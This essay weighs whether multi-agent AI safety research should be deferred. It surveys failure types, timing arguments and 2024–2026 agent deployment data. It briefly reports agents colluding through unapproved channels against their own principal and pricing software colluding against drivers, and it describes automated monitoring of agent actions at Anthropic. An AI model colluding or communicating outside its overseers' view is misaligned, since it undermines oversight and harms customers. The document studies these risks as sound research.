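# Should work on multi-agent AI safety wait? The arguments from timing, tractability and sequence

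## What is being deferred, and on what grounds?

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of how interactions between AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent that harm. It is a small part of AI safety research, most of which is about whether a single system is robust and does what its developers want.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A program that books a trip, pays for it and later seeks a refund from the airline fits this definition much better than a chatbot that answers one question. As companies deploy more agents, the agents will interact more often, and some of the harm they cause will come from those interactions. Some researchers accept this but still think that work on multi-agent safety can wait. They think that too few agents interact today for it to matter, that the problems will be easier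 to study later, or that studying groups of agents is a distraction until single agents behave safely.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Single-agent alignment means making one AI system reliably do what its principal intends. An interaction risk is a risk of harm that arises from how agents affect one another, and that testers could not detect by examining any one of the agents alone.

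*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into three kinds, by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failing to cooperate despite a shared goal. For example, driving on the left or the right is safe only if everyone uses the same side. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training and in 31 with it. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the results don't indicate how often such clashes will occur. They do show that a tester who checked either model alone, against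 its own convention, would have passed it.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate when agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a partly competitive situation in which some agent could have done better without another doing worse. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose at the last minute. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody has one, the restaurants fill up with phantom bookings and nobody can get a table.

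Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms somebody else. The standard example is petrol stations that let software set their prices. Each program may learn that it earns more when nobody undercuts, and drivers then pay more even though no station owner proposed a cartel. Hammond and colleagues use the German retail petrol market as their case study and point out that such pricing software is primitive compared with current AI.

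The three failures also change in different ways as agents become more capable, which matters for any argument about timing. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing an aim that sets it against others.

Seven factors make these failures more likely. Agents hold private information, so they bluff or misjudge each other. Errors spread through networks, and agents built on the same model can all fail at once. Competition can favour ruthless agents over considerate ones. Agents that adapt to each other can fall into feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. An agent may be unable to make a promise that others believe, or may commit itself to a threat it ought to drop. A group can have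 abilities or aims that none of its members has. Having many agents also gives an attacker more points of entry.

### One principal or many

In a single-principal system, several agents work for one party. Such systems are already ordinary products. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* lists several, including Claude Code, a programming tool that hands subtasks to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on one task. The AI developer Anthropic used a larger team to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents the same prompt and their own virtual machines. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new.

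A multi-principal system is one in which agents acting for different principals interact, as when a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's. The practical difference is control. Anthropic can rewrite the prompt, close the forum or switch off all 45 agents, but a buyer can do none of this to the seller's agent. Hammond and colleagues conclude that remedies that rely on giving every agent the same learning algorithm, or on changing the agents' goals, will probably not help where self-interested companies build their agents independently.

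As a first guess, miscoordination matches single-principal systems and conflict matches multi-principal ones, but there are exceptions. Two self-driving cars with different owners share an overwhelming interest in not colliding, and agents that work for one principal can collude against that principal. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes such collusion in incidents where agents of a single developer coordinated through channels nobody had approved. The paper's more general point is that safety properties often fail to compose, meaning that a group can lack a good property even when each of its members has it.

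### What the work consists of

"Multi-agent safety work" covers activities that share little besides their subject. Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. For a question about timing, it is more useful to divide the work by what must exist before it can start.

Theoretical work needs little besides researchers. Theorists don't need deployed agents to study which bargains self-interested agents will strike, or when a group acquires a goal that no member has.

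Experiments and evaluations need agents, but the agents don't have to be deployed. Researchers can put them in a simulated market or a shared codebase and observe how they behave, or test a new model with a range of partners before its release. Developers still do little of this. Anderson reviewed the safety documents that developers publish with new models and found hardly any tests of how a model behaves in a group.

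Shared infrastructure and standards include protocols that let agents exchange messages securely and hold each other to agreements, as well as rules on who is liable when no single agent caused the harm. This work needs adopters, and it has a rough deadline called lock-in, the point after which so many people have built on a design that it is too hard to change.

Monitoring means watching live systems for collusion, attacks or spreading errors. It cannot begin until those systems are running, although engineers can build the tools for it earlier.

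A reason to postpone one kind of multi-agent safety work may not apply to another. For example, the claim that experiments on today's agents are uninformative is not a reason to delay work on protocols that companies are adopting today.

### Three arguments for waiting

A deferral argument is a reason for doing multi-agent safety work later. Three such arguments come up often, usually in a sentence or two. They appear below with the premises they need.

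**Wait for scale**

1. Interaction risks become serious only when many agents meet, with real powers and little human checking.
2. Agents do not yet meet on those terms.
3. When they do, researchers will have enough warning to respond before the harm is severe or permanent.
4. So the work should begin when deployment reaches that scale.

This argument circulates without a named author. Its second premise has credible support from people who reject its conclusion. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that systems of advanced agents were still rare, or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and gave this as one reason for the neglect they criticized. *New Report*, an announcement published the same month by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the research funder behind their work, concedes that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Both still call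 for urgent work. Their position is consistent because the argument also needs its third premise, about warning time, and they expect the change to come fast. The second premise is a claim about a particular date, so it needs to be checked again each year as deployment grows.

**Wait for tractability**

1. How advanced agents will treat each other depends on details of their training, memory, tools and surroundings that nobody knows yet.
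2. Findings from today's agents and from simplified games therefore carry over badly.
3. Later researchers will have the real agents and realistic places to test them.
4. An hour of work will then buy more progress than it does now, so the hour is better spent then.

Here too, the premises are easier to find in print than the conclusion. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, holds that toy experiments with current language models cannot give robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, part of a call for research proposals, says a lack of realistic test environments is holding up empirical work on multi-principal systems. Neither recommends waiting. The paper proposes that researchers turn from canonical games to specific properties of agents, including some that appear only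 when agents interact, and the foundation offers to fund the missing environments. The foundation's offer exposes a weakness in the third premise, because somebody has to build better test environments, and building them is multi-agent safety work. The premise is safer where the improvement doesn't depend on such work, as when a company releases a more capable model for commercial reasons and researchers can use it.

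**Alignment first**

1. An agent that does not reliably do what its principal intends is dangerous on its own, and no arrangement among such agents is dependable.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced agents reliable in this sense.
3. Work on interaction either needs aligned agents as its raw material or will be easy once they exist.
4. So researchers should solve single-agent alignment, or get most of the way, before they turn to groups.

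Hammond and colleagues report this argument as the other cause of neglect: even the simpler single-agent problem is far from solved, and the multi-agent problem is strictly more complex. The third premise can be read as two different claims, and people who share the conclusion may hold only one of them. The first is that single-agent alignment must be solved before multi-agent work can be done. The second is that little work will remain once it is solved. The forum post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* lends some support to the second, since it finds little compelling explanation so far of why interactions among many aligned AIs would be catastrophic. Akbir, in *Why multi-agent safety is important*, argues instead that a complementary set of problems would remain even if researchers had solved single-agent alignment. The second claim also supports a stronger conclusion than its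 proponents may want, because if aligned agents will get along without help, their interactions never need to be studied.

### Later, less, or never

All three arguments conclude with "later". People who sound as if they agree with them often mean something else.

"Less at the margin" means that, given what others already do, the next researcher or grant would do more good elsewhere. This position is compatible with plenty of multi-agent work today, and it doesn't specify when the verdict would change. Paul Christiano took roughly this position in his exchange with Andrew Critch about whether aligned systems would still fail one another. "Never" is the stronger claim that the problem is unreal, will solve itself, or is one that human researchers cannot affect. Evidence that agents have spread bears directly on "later", because under the scale argument their spread is the signal to start.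 It bears on "less" only to the extent that it changes the size of the problem relative to its rivals, and it need not persuade someone who says "never".

The most prominent example of apparent deferral belongs to a fourth position, "not us". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that match or beat the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper names four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user asks for. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee. Structural risks are harms that arise from the dynamics among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour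 or one system's alignment would have prevented. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

Shah and colleagues leave approaches to structural risks to future work for several reasons. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. An AI developer is badly placed to deal with these risks, which often require new norms or institutions. What counts as a solution may be a political question for many parties, and a single technical fix is unlikely to solve most of the problems. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques will at least help people carry out whatever solutions they choose.

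They set aside both structural risks and mistakes, but they call only mistakes improbable. They say only that their examples of structural risks may or may not amount to severe harm. They don't argue from scale or make alignment a precondition. They reject waiting outright for severe harm in general, because it would be unacceptable to let such harm happen before deciding how to mitigate it.

Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risks does point towards delay. They say that the causes stretch over long enough periods that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. That is true of several of their examples, such as a gradual loss of human control over the economy, but not of two cars that swerve towards each other or a market that crashes in an afternoon. Interaction risks only partly overlap with DeepMind's structural risks, and the fast ones fit badly into any of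 the paper's four areas. The paper is therefore weak evidence that a leading developer thinks interaction risks can wait. It is better evidence that the developer regards a large share of them as somebody else's job, which has the same practical effect if nobody else does the work.

### When would the work matter at all?

Soto (2024), in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, divides the future into two steps. People first introduce agents with certain properties into society, and those agents then interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research has traditionally dealt with the first step, and Soto thinks that anyone who would ignore the second should explain why. In his view, work on the second step will make a difference only if no single AI comes to dominate all the others, single-agent alignment goes well enough, and capable AI does not solve coordination problems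 by itself.

Soto thinks that doubt about the first condition is the most common ground for dismissing the subject. Some researchers expect one system to pass a threshold, improve itself very quickly and leave every rival behind, in which case only that system's properties matter. He replies that nobody should be nearly certain of this, and that the struggle beforehand could shape the winner. Hammond and colleagues observe that software copies easily, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances. Even a dominant AI with a single principal might well consist of many copies, which could still fail to coordinate.

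The condition about alignment concerns what the work depends on, which is separate from the order in which people do it, so it does not concede "alignment first". A protocol for agents may be worthless unless alignment succeeds and still have to be ready on the day it does. Soto calls shaping individual agents the natural first thing to look at, with their interactions a strong second, but he still wants work on the knowledge and infrastructure for multi-agent safety under way now. He holds this view even though he lists serious obstacles to multi-agent experiments and grants that current agents are not good enough to give the signal researchers need.

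For the last condition, he estimates a 65% chance that sufficiently intelligent AIs, each aligned with its own principal, would not automatically solve catastrophic conflict. This is one researcher's judgement and is not based on a model. It leaves a substantial 35% chance that the work is unnecessary, which is the reason to take seriously the idea of delegation to AI, or leaving the problem to later and more capable systems.

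Soto was thinking of catastrophe, and the conditions are hard to meet only at that scale. They already hold for petrol prices, where no single AI dominates the market, the pricing programs do roughly what station owners want, and no smarter system has intervened on behalf of drivers.

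## When is it right to leave a foreseeable problem until later?

The arguments from scale, tractability and sequence all depend on comparing an hour of work today with an hour of work later. Many foreseeable problems can safely wait. A family that will need a bigger house in ten years has no reason to choose the curtains now, though it may have good reason to start saving. Most of the general reasoning about such choices comes from two papers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) and one book on technology policy.

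### Better knowledge against lost time

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when an hour of work on reducing such risk does the most good. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was more pressing, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work easier.

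Some work, however, loses value with delay. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one. Ord calls this course setting. A degree is also worth more at the start of a career, when there is more time left to use it. Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours of their work later, although he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

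Ord also points to serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in a fixed order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, even if there are ten times as many of them. Deep research may be similar. He is less sure of this factor than of the others, since the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most.

He concludes that people should begin with general-purpose work, such as building a field and deciding what it should study, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on the field's growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He makes an exception for early research on specific risks that helps build or direct the field. A few such studies may show whether a risk is credible,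 or give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

This advice only partly applies to multi-agent safety, because Ord was reasoning about a danger decades away. He cited a survey whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years ahead. Interaction risks are closer, since station owners already use pricing software and companies already sell teams of coding agents. Researchers can therefore see these risks much more clearly, so they lose less by starting early. Building a field is also less useful, because a doctoral student who starts today will be little help with a problem that arrives next year.

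### Changing things while they are cheap to change

Waiting can also make a problem harder to fix. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a new technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance, and nobody at the time could have predicted the car's larger effects with enough confidence to justify restricting it.

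Collingridge advised decision-makers facing this problem to assume that they will often be wrong, and to prefer options whose faults they can discover early and correct easily. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

The dilemma applies mostly to decisions that commit people, such as laws and technical standards. A study of how agents bargain doesn't commit anyone, and if it is misguided, it mainly wastes the researchers' time. A premature standard can do more damage because its mistakes affect everyone who adopts it. A good argument for delaying regulation may therefore not justify delaying research, and research done in the meantime can shorten the period in which regulators know too little to act.

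A late change is also harder to make when more parties have to agree to it. In a multi-principal system, such as one built on a shared messaging protocol, a change may require thousands of parties to act, and each may prefer to let the others go first. Problems in single-principal systems are therefore usually easier to fix later, although a company can come to depend on its own agents so heavily that it hesitates to change them.

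### A worked example

This example uses fictitious numbers to illustrate how lead time interacts with an uncertain deadline. Suppose a research programme takes 24 months. Its results will be needed in 12 months with probability 0.3, in 24 months with probability 0.4, and in 48 months with probability 0.3.

If the programme starts now, it finishes in month 24 and is late only if the need arises in month 12, which has a 30% chance of happening. If it starts in a year and runs at the same speed, it finishes in month 36 and is late unless the need arises in month 48 or later, so the chance of being late rises to 70%.

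Someone who favours waiting will reply that the work will go faster a year from now. The table shows the results for several speeds of work. Programmes that finish on time count as zero months late in the average lateness.

| Plan | Results ready | Chance of being late | Average lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, work for 24 months | Month 24 | 30% | 3.6 months |
| Start in a year, work for 24 months | Month 36 | 70% | 12 months |
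| Start in a year, work for 18 months | Month 30 | 70% | 7.8 months |
| Start in a year, work for 12 months | Month 24 | 30% | 3.6 months |

A year's wait delays the results unless it shortens the work by at least a year, which here means doing it in half the time. A saving of six months reduces the average lateness, but the results still miss the 24-month date, so the chance of being late stays at 70%.

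Which of those two figures matters more depends on the harm. If pricing software is overcharging drivers, a remedy that comes six months late means six more months of high prices. If the harm is permanent, a remedy that comes even a day late may be useless.

So far the example has assumed that researchers already know what to work on. Suppose instead that a programme that starts today has a probability q of addressing the wrong problem and producing nothing useful, while one that starts in a year is sure to address the right problem. If both take 24 months, starting now succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − q), and waiting succeeds with probability 0.3. Starting now is therefore better whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%, even if the programme is slightly more likely than not to address the wrong problem. But if waiting also halves the length of the work, waiting succeeds with probability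 0.7, and any risk of addressing the wrong problem makes waiting the better choice.

It is harsh to assume that a mistaken programme runs to its end. If the researchers notice their mistake after a year and begin again, they finish in month 36, as they would have if they had waited, so they lose a year of labour but no time. It is also generous to assume that somebody will identify the right problem during a year of waiting. Researchers who wait can learn a good deal by watching what companies release, but if the only way to find the right problem is to try, they will be no closer to it after a year in which nobody does.

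### What other people will do

The example has only one programme working on the problem. In practice other people will work on it too, and the later the danger arrives, the more of them will have done so. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this fact to argue for more early research than Ord had recommended. Each contribution counts for more if the danger arrives soon, when few people have worked on it, whereas one more hour adds little if many already have. People who start later can help only if the danger arrives late.

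The argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. So going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 200, which makes an extra year about ten times as valuable in the smaller field. In general, an extra unit of work raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total relevant work people will do before they need the solution.

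He then compares work on a problem that arrives soon (S) with work on one that arrives later (L). Here v is the value of an extra unit of work, p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is the relevance of today's work to it. The nearsightedness Ord describes affects n.

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In his application, "soon" means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and "later" means in the 50 years after that. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra hour on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the late one.

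That calculation leaves out Ord's point that early work can attract more work. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which both fields grow exponentially, so raising the total work done by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

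These figures are very uncertain because each rests on between five and eight guesses, which differ enormously. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The structure of the argument is more useful than the figures, because it shows why a low chance that a problem arrives soon isn't enough reason to ignore that possibility. Ord accepted this and added a note to his essay saying that the effect can be large.

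Cotton-Barratt also suggests why people might neglect early scenarios even when they shouldn't. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will look as if she wasted her time 99 times in 100, and it is hard to ask anybody to spend 20 years that way. He also warns that if too many people loudly prepare for an early date and nothing happens, they may find it harder to get attention for the later, more likely date.

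If a problem's timing is uncertain, one response is to spread the work across several possible dates. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's choices. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* adds that the same risk can work differently at different dates. For example, if climate change has large effects within the next decade, unforeseen feedbacks are a more likely cause than gradual warming. Interaction risks may also change over time. A remedy for coding agents that overwrite each other's files today might do nothing about the problems caused by much more capable agents that bargain for rival companies in ten years.

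Another response is to wait for a signal. A reader of the forum post *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which announced Cotton-Barratt's report, raised the possibility of unambiguous signposts on the way to superhuman AI. The signal would have to come before the need by at least the length of the programme, which is 24 months in the worked example. Those 24 months include no time for people to argue about whether the signal is real.

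### How much work is under way?

If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt expects, the case for starting depends on how much work others are doing. There is little multi-agent safety research, but it is easy to understate the amount.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found only six papers on the theme that safe individual systems do not guarantee a safe group. Their sample contained 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety. They wanted to know how the two fields deal with each other, so they looked for themes only in the 163 papers that engaged substantially with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. A language model identified 15 themes in those papers, and collective safety was the rarest. The count shows how seldom ethics and safety researchers engage with each other's field on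 this subject, but it is a poor measure of how many people study it within either field.

Another part of the same study gives a better idea of the total. One of the two researchers read titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed. Conflicts between agents' goals received 66 labels, miscoordination also received 66, social dilemmas and coercive behaviour together received 42, and collusion received 6. Because one paper can carry several labels, these represent between 66 and 180 papers, or roughly 2% to 5% of the sample. Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) received 82 labels, and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the designer wanted) received 97. By that standard, researchers have not neglected goal conflicts or miscoordination, but they have written very little about collusion. The counts rest on one person's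 judgement, and the sample ends in July 2025.

A joint funding call in June 2026 also offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, with awards due in autumn 2026. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, these grants add to r, which slightly lowers the value of the next researcher's work. If they pay for realistic test environments, they may also raise n by making everyone's work more relevant to the agents that companies will deploy.

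Multi-agent safety is on the international research agenda, but not at the top. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff from AI developers and government safety institutes, contributed to a shared list of priorities for AI safety research in connection with a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They gave trustworthy interaction between agents its own heading and made multi-agent stability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But the three research priorities they called critical in light of the past year were misuse, the safety of models anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight.

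For single-principal systems, the contributors in Singapore called for safe ways to delegate tasks and ways to stop one agent's error from spreading to the rest. For multi-principal systems, they called for agents that can cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. Researchers have made progress on cooperation among simpler learning agents, but nobody has yet transferred those techniques to the most advanced systems. Developers also do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors. This gap is unusually concrete because the methods exist and researchers need to test whether they work in advanced systems.

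### Why neglect is not enough

A small current effort strengthens the case for starting only if the work is tractable. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, dividing by r makes an hour of work in a small field more valuable, but the result is still multiplied by n. If today's work has no bearing on the eventual problem, n is zero and the hour is worth nothing, however small the field. Hardly anyone works on preventing earthquakes, for example, but that is not a good reason to start. A field may be small because capable people looked at it and found no way to make progress.

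The logarithmic rule cannot show whether that has happened, because it applies when people have little idea how hard the problem is. It also fails for very small fields. As r approaches zero, the rule gives the first hour of work infinite value, but researchers may need colleagues, shared tools and test environments before any of them gets far. The tenth researcher can therefore be worth more than the first. This favours early work that makes later work possible, which is close to Ord's advice.

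Finally, r includes future work. A field that is nearly empty today may be crowded before the need arises, in which case an early researcher adds less than she expects. The spread of agents brings the need closer, which favours starting now, but it also brings in engineers with better evidence, who may do some of the work anyway. Those engineers are most likely to turn up where their employer bears the cost of failure. A company whose own coding agents get in each other's way has good reason to pay someone to fix them. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether its pricing agent colludes with a competitor's, because customers bear the cost of collusion.

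## How far did the deployment of agents grow from 2024 to 2026?

The argument from scale depends on how widely agents are deployed. The evidence for 2024 is mostly judgement, such as Hammond and colleagues' view that systems of advanced agents were still rare. Most of the useful counts begin in 2025, and the most detailed date from the summer and autumn of 2026. Many of these counts come from companies that sell agents or sell websites protection against them.

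### What "scale" could mean

Growth in deployment most plainly means growth in the number of agents running at once. The number of possible contacts between agents grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. But a thousand agents that each sort the email of a different office may never interact. The share of agents that deal with other agents, and the number of principals those agents serve, matter more for interaction risks.

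Scale can also mean how long an agent works before a person checks on it. Two shopping agents can't bid a price up very far if their owners have to approve every offer. Finally, scale can mean the value at stake, since two agents that negotiate the sale of a company can do more damage than a thousand that book haircuts.

Someone who wants to wait can accept that some of these measures are already high, as long as they are not yet all high in the same place. Ten thousand agents would not refute the argument for waiting if they were closely supervised, or if they were unsupervised but never interacted.

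### Companies that use agents

The consultancy McKinsey asks about agents in its yearly survey of companies, defining them as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. The Montana Standard reported that in the summer of 2025, 23% of organisations were scaling such a system somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) found that the share scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, but had stayed at 22% among the rest.

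A company counts as scaling agents if it does so in even one function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey (2025) found that no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any given function, and in 2026 the highest figure was about 12%. Large-scale use was therefore unusual in any given department, even though two in five big companies had it somewhere. About 20% of respondents in 2026 said that running costs had limited their use of AI, which may slow the spread of agents.

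Over the same year, the share of organisations that regularly used any kind of AI rose only from 88% to 89%, so statistics on general AI use are a poor measure of how far agents have spread.

The wording of a survey question can also change the answer a great deal. In a survey that looked ahead to 2026, Anthropic, which sells agents, found that 57% of organisations deployed them for work with several stages, including 16% that used them for processes spanning several teams. "Deploying" is easier to claim than "scaling", which may explain much of the gap between this figure and McKinsey's. Neither figure shows how many agents a company runs or whether they interact, so a firm with one agent that checks invoices may give the same answer as a firm with a thousand agents that hand each other work.

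Much of what agents do is programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of agents that developers run through the company's public interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those agents' tool use. Anthropic also found that the share of software projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

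Activity on GitHub as a whole has grown even faster. Programmers and their tools made roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). That is a pace of 14 billion a year. The increase can't all be credited to agents. Claude Code made 2.6 million of the weekly commits, or 4.5% of the public ones, and the number of commits also depends on how finely programmers and their tools divide the work.

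### Teams that work for one principal

The largest known groups of agents work inside the companies that develop them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, based on Anthropic's own disclosure, that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The company's total may be higher, since this figure covers only one platform. The figure also doesn't show how many of the agents worked together. If most were on separate tasks, they had few interactions with each other.

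OpenAI (2026) measured working time instead. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That is almost 25 hours, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The median researcher by agent use had used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by August was spending more than $600 a day on them at list prices.

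Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun is a more detailed example of a team of agents. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 10 million downloads a month. Sumner, who co-founded it and now works at Anthropic, used Anthropic's agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust between 4 and 14 May 2026. He describes the process on the Bun website. At its largest, the team had 64 copies of Claude working at once, in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote a change, two checked it for mistakes, and the fourth applied their corrections.

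The copies got in each other's way within about two minutes of the first full run. One set aside unfinished changes in the code they all shared, another brought them back, and a later command discarded unsaved work. This is miscoordination, since every copy had the same goal. Each command is normal for a programmer working alone. Sumner stopped the run and had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. He then divided the team among four separate copies of the code.

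Sumner found that new instructions were not always enough. Some of Bun's tests deliberately use up the computer's memory, disk or network connections, and many agents were running tests on the same machine, so he had the operating system limit what each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The project succeeded by most standards. The team wrote about a million lines of code, and all of Bun's existing tests passed before Sumner adopted the new version. Nineteen new faults were found afterwards, and Anthropic (2026) says developers have fixed them all. It says the project cost around $165,000 at list prices, and that a rewrite of this size used to cost $3 million to $4 million in engineering time over four years. Anthropic sells the agents and published the account as a guide for customers, so it had little reason to dwell on projects that went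 badly. It also describes a smaller rewrite by another employee, Mike Krieger, who used hundreds of agents to produce 165,000 lines of code over a weekend.

These projects moved agent teams from the laboratory into ordinary products. Anthropic shipped the new Bun inside Claude Code in June 2026, so a mistake that the 64 copies made together and their reviewers missed could reach many users.

### How closely people watch

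METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Next Web gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, along with METR's remark that this was near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. These figures estimate how hard a task a model can finish, which doesn't show how long people let agents work unsupervised.

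There is less evidence on how independently the agents worked. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading his agents' output and adjusting their instructions. Krieger left Claude to test his new program overnight, repair whatever broke and test it again, four nights in a row. Across Anthropic's research and development, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic stressed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company had measured, an assessment also reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

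At this volume, however, most of the checking is automatic. Mint reports that a monitoring program screens every action on Anthropic's internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate program scans records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. The people who assign the work also look at the results, so human oversight extends beyond those 50. But nobody could read a billion decisions, so human oversight depends heavily on how well the monitoring programs select the cases that people see.

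Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so a developer already considers this kind of interaction risk worth monitoring in its own systems.

### Agents on other people's websites

Agents that browse the web for their users act for many principals. Measurements of them are easy to misread because people call very different programs "AI agents". Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people on the web. Bots include all automated visitors, and many are crawlers, which copy pages to train a model or build a search index. Crawlers don't do tasks for a user, such as comparing hotels or filling in a form. But a reader of Wheatley's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed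 that of humans* (2026) might conclude from the title that agents, rather than bots in general, had overtaken people by June.

Three companies that sell bot detection have published figures that help separate agents from other bots. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports DataDome's figures, and Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* reports HUMAN Security's. The third set is in Packer's *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (2026), which counts only assistants that can browse and act on a site for a person. A request is a single action, such as loading a page.

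| Data from | What the company counted | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome, in Help Net Security | All AI traffic, mostly crawlers | July to September | Nearly 25 billion requests, up 41.5% on the previous quarter |
| DataDome, in Help Net Security | Browsers that agents operate | August to September | From 12.5 million to 58.2 million requests |
| HUMAN Security, in Search Engine Journal | Agents, without crawlers | August to October | About 8 times as many requests |
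| Packer | Agents acting for a person, as a share of 9.8 million visitors | 30 days to late November | 0.2% |

Agents were thus growing quickly in number from a very low level. In DataDome's data, the 58.2 million requests from agents' browsers in September were well under 1% of the AI traffic it recorded that quarter. Packer found that bots made up 44% of all visitors. Excluding them raises the share of agents only to 0.35%, or about one visitor in 300. His figure is somewhat more credible because his company sells agent detection and would benefit from a larger one.

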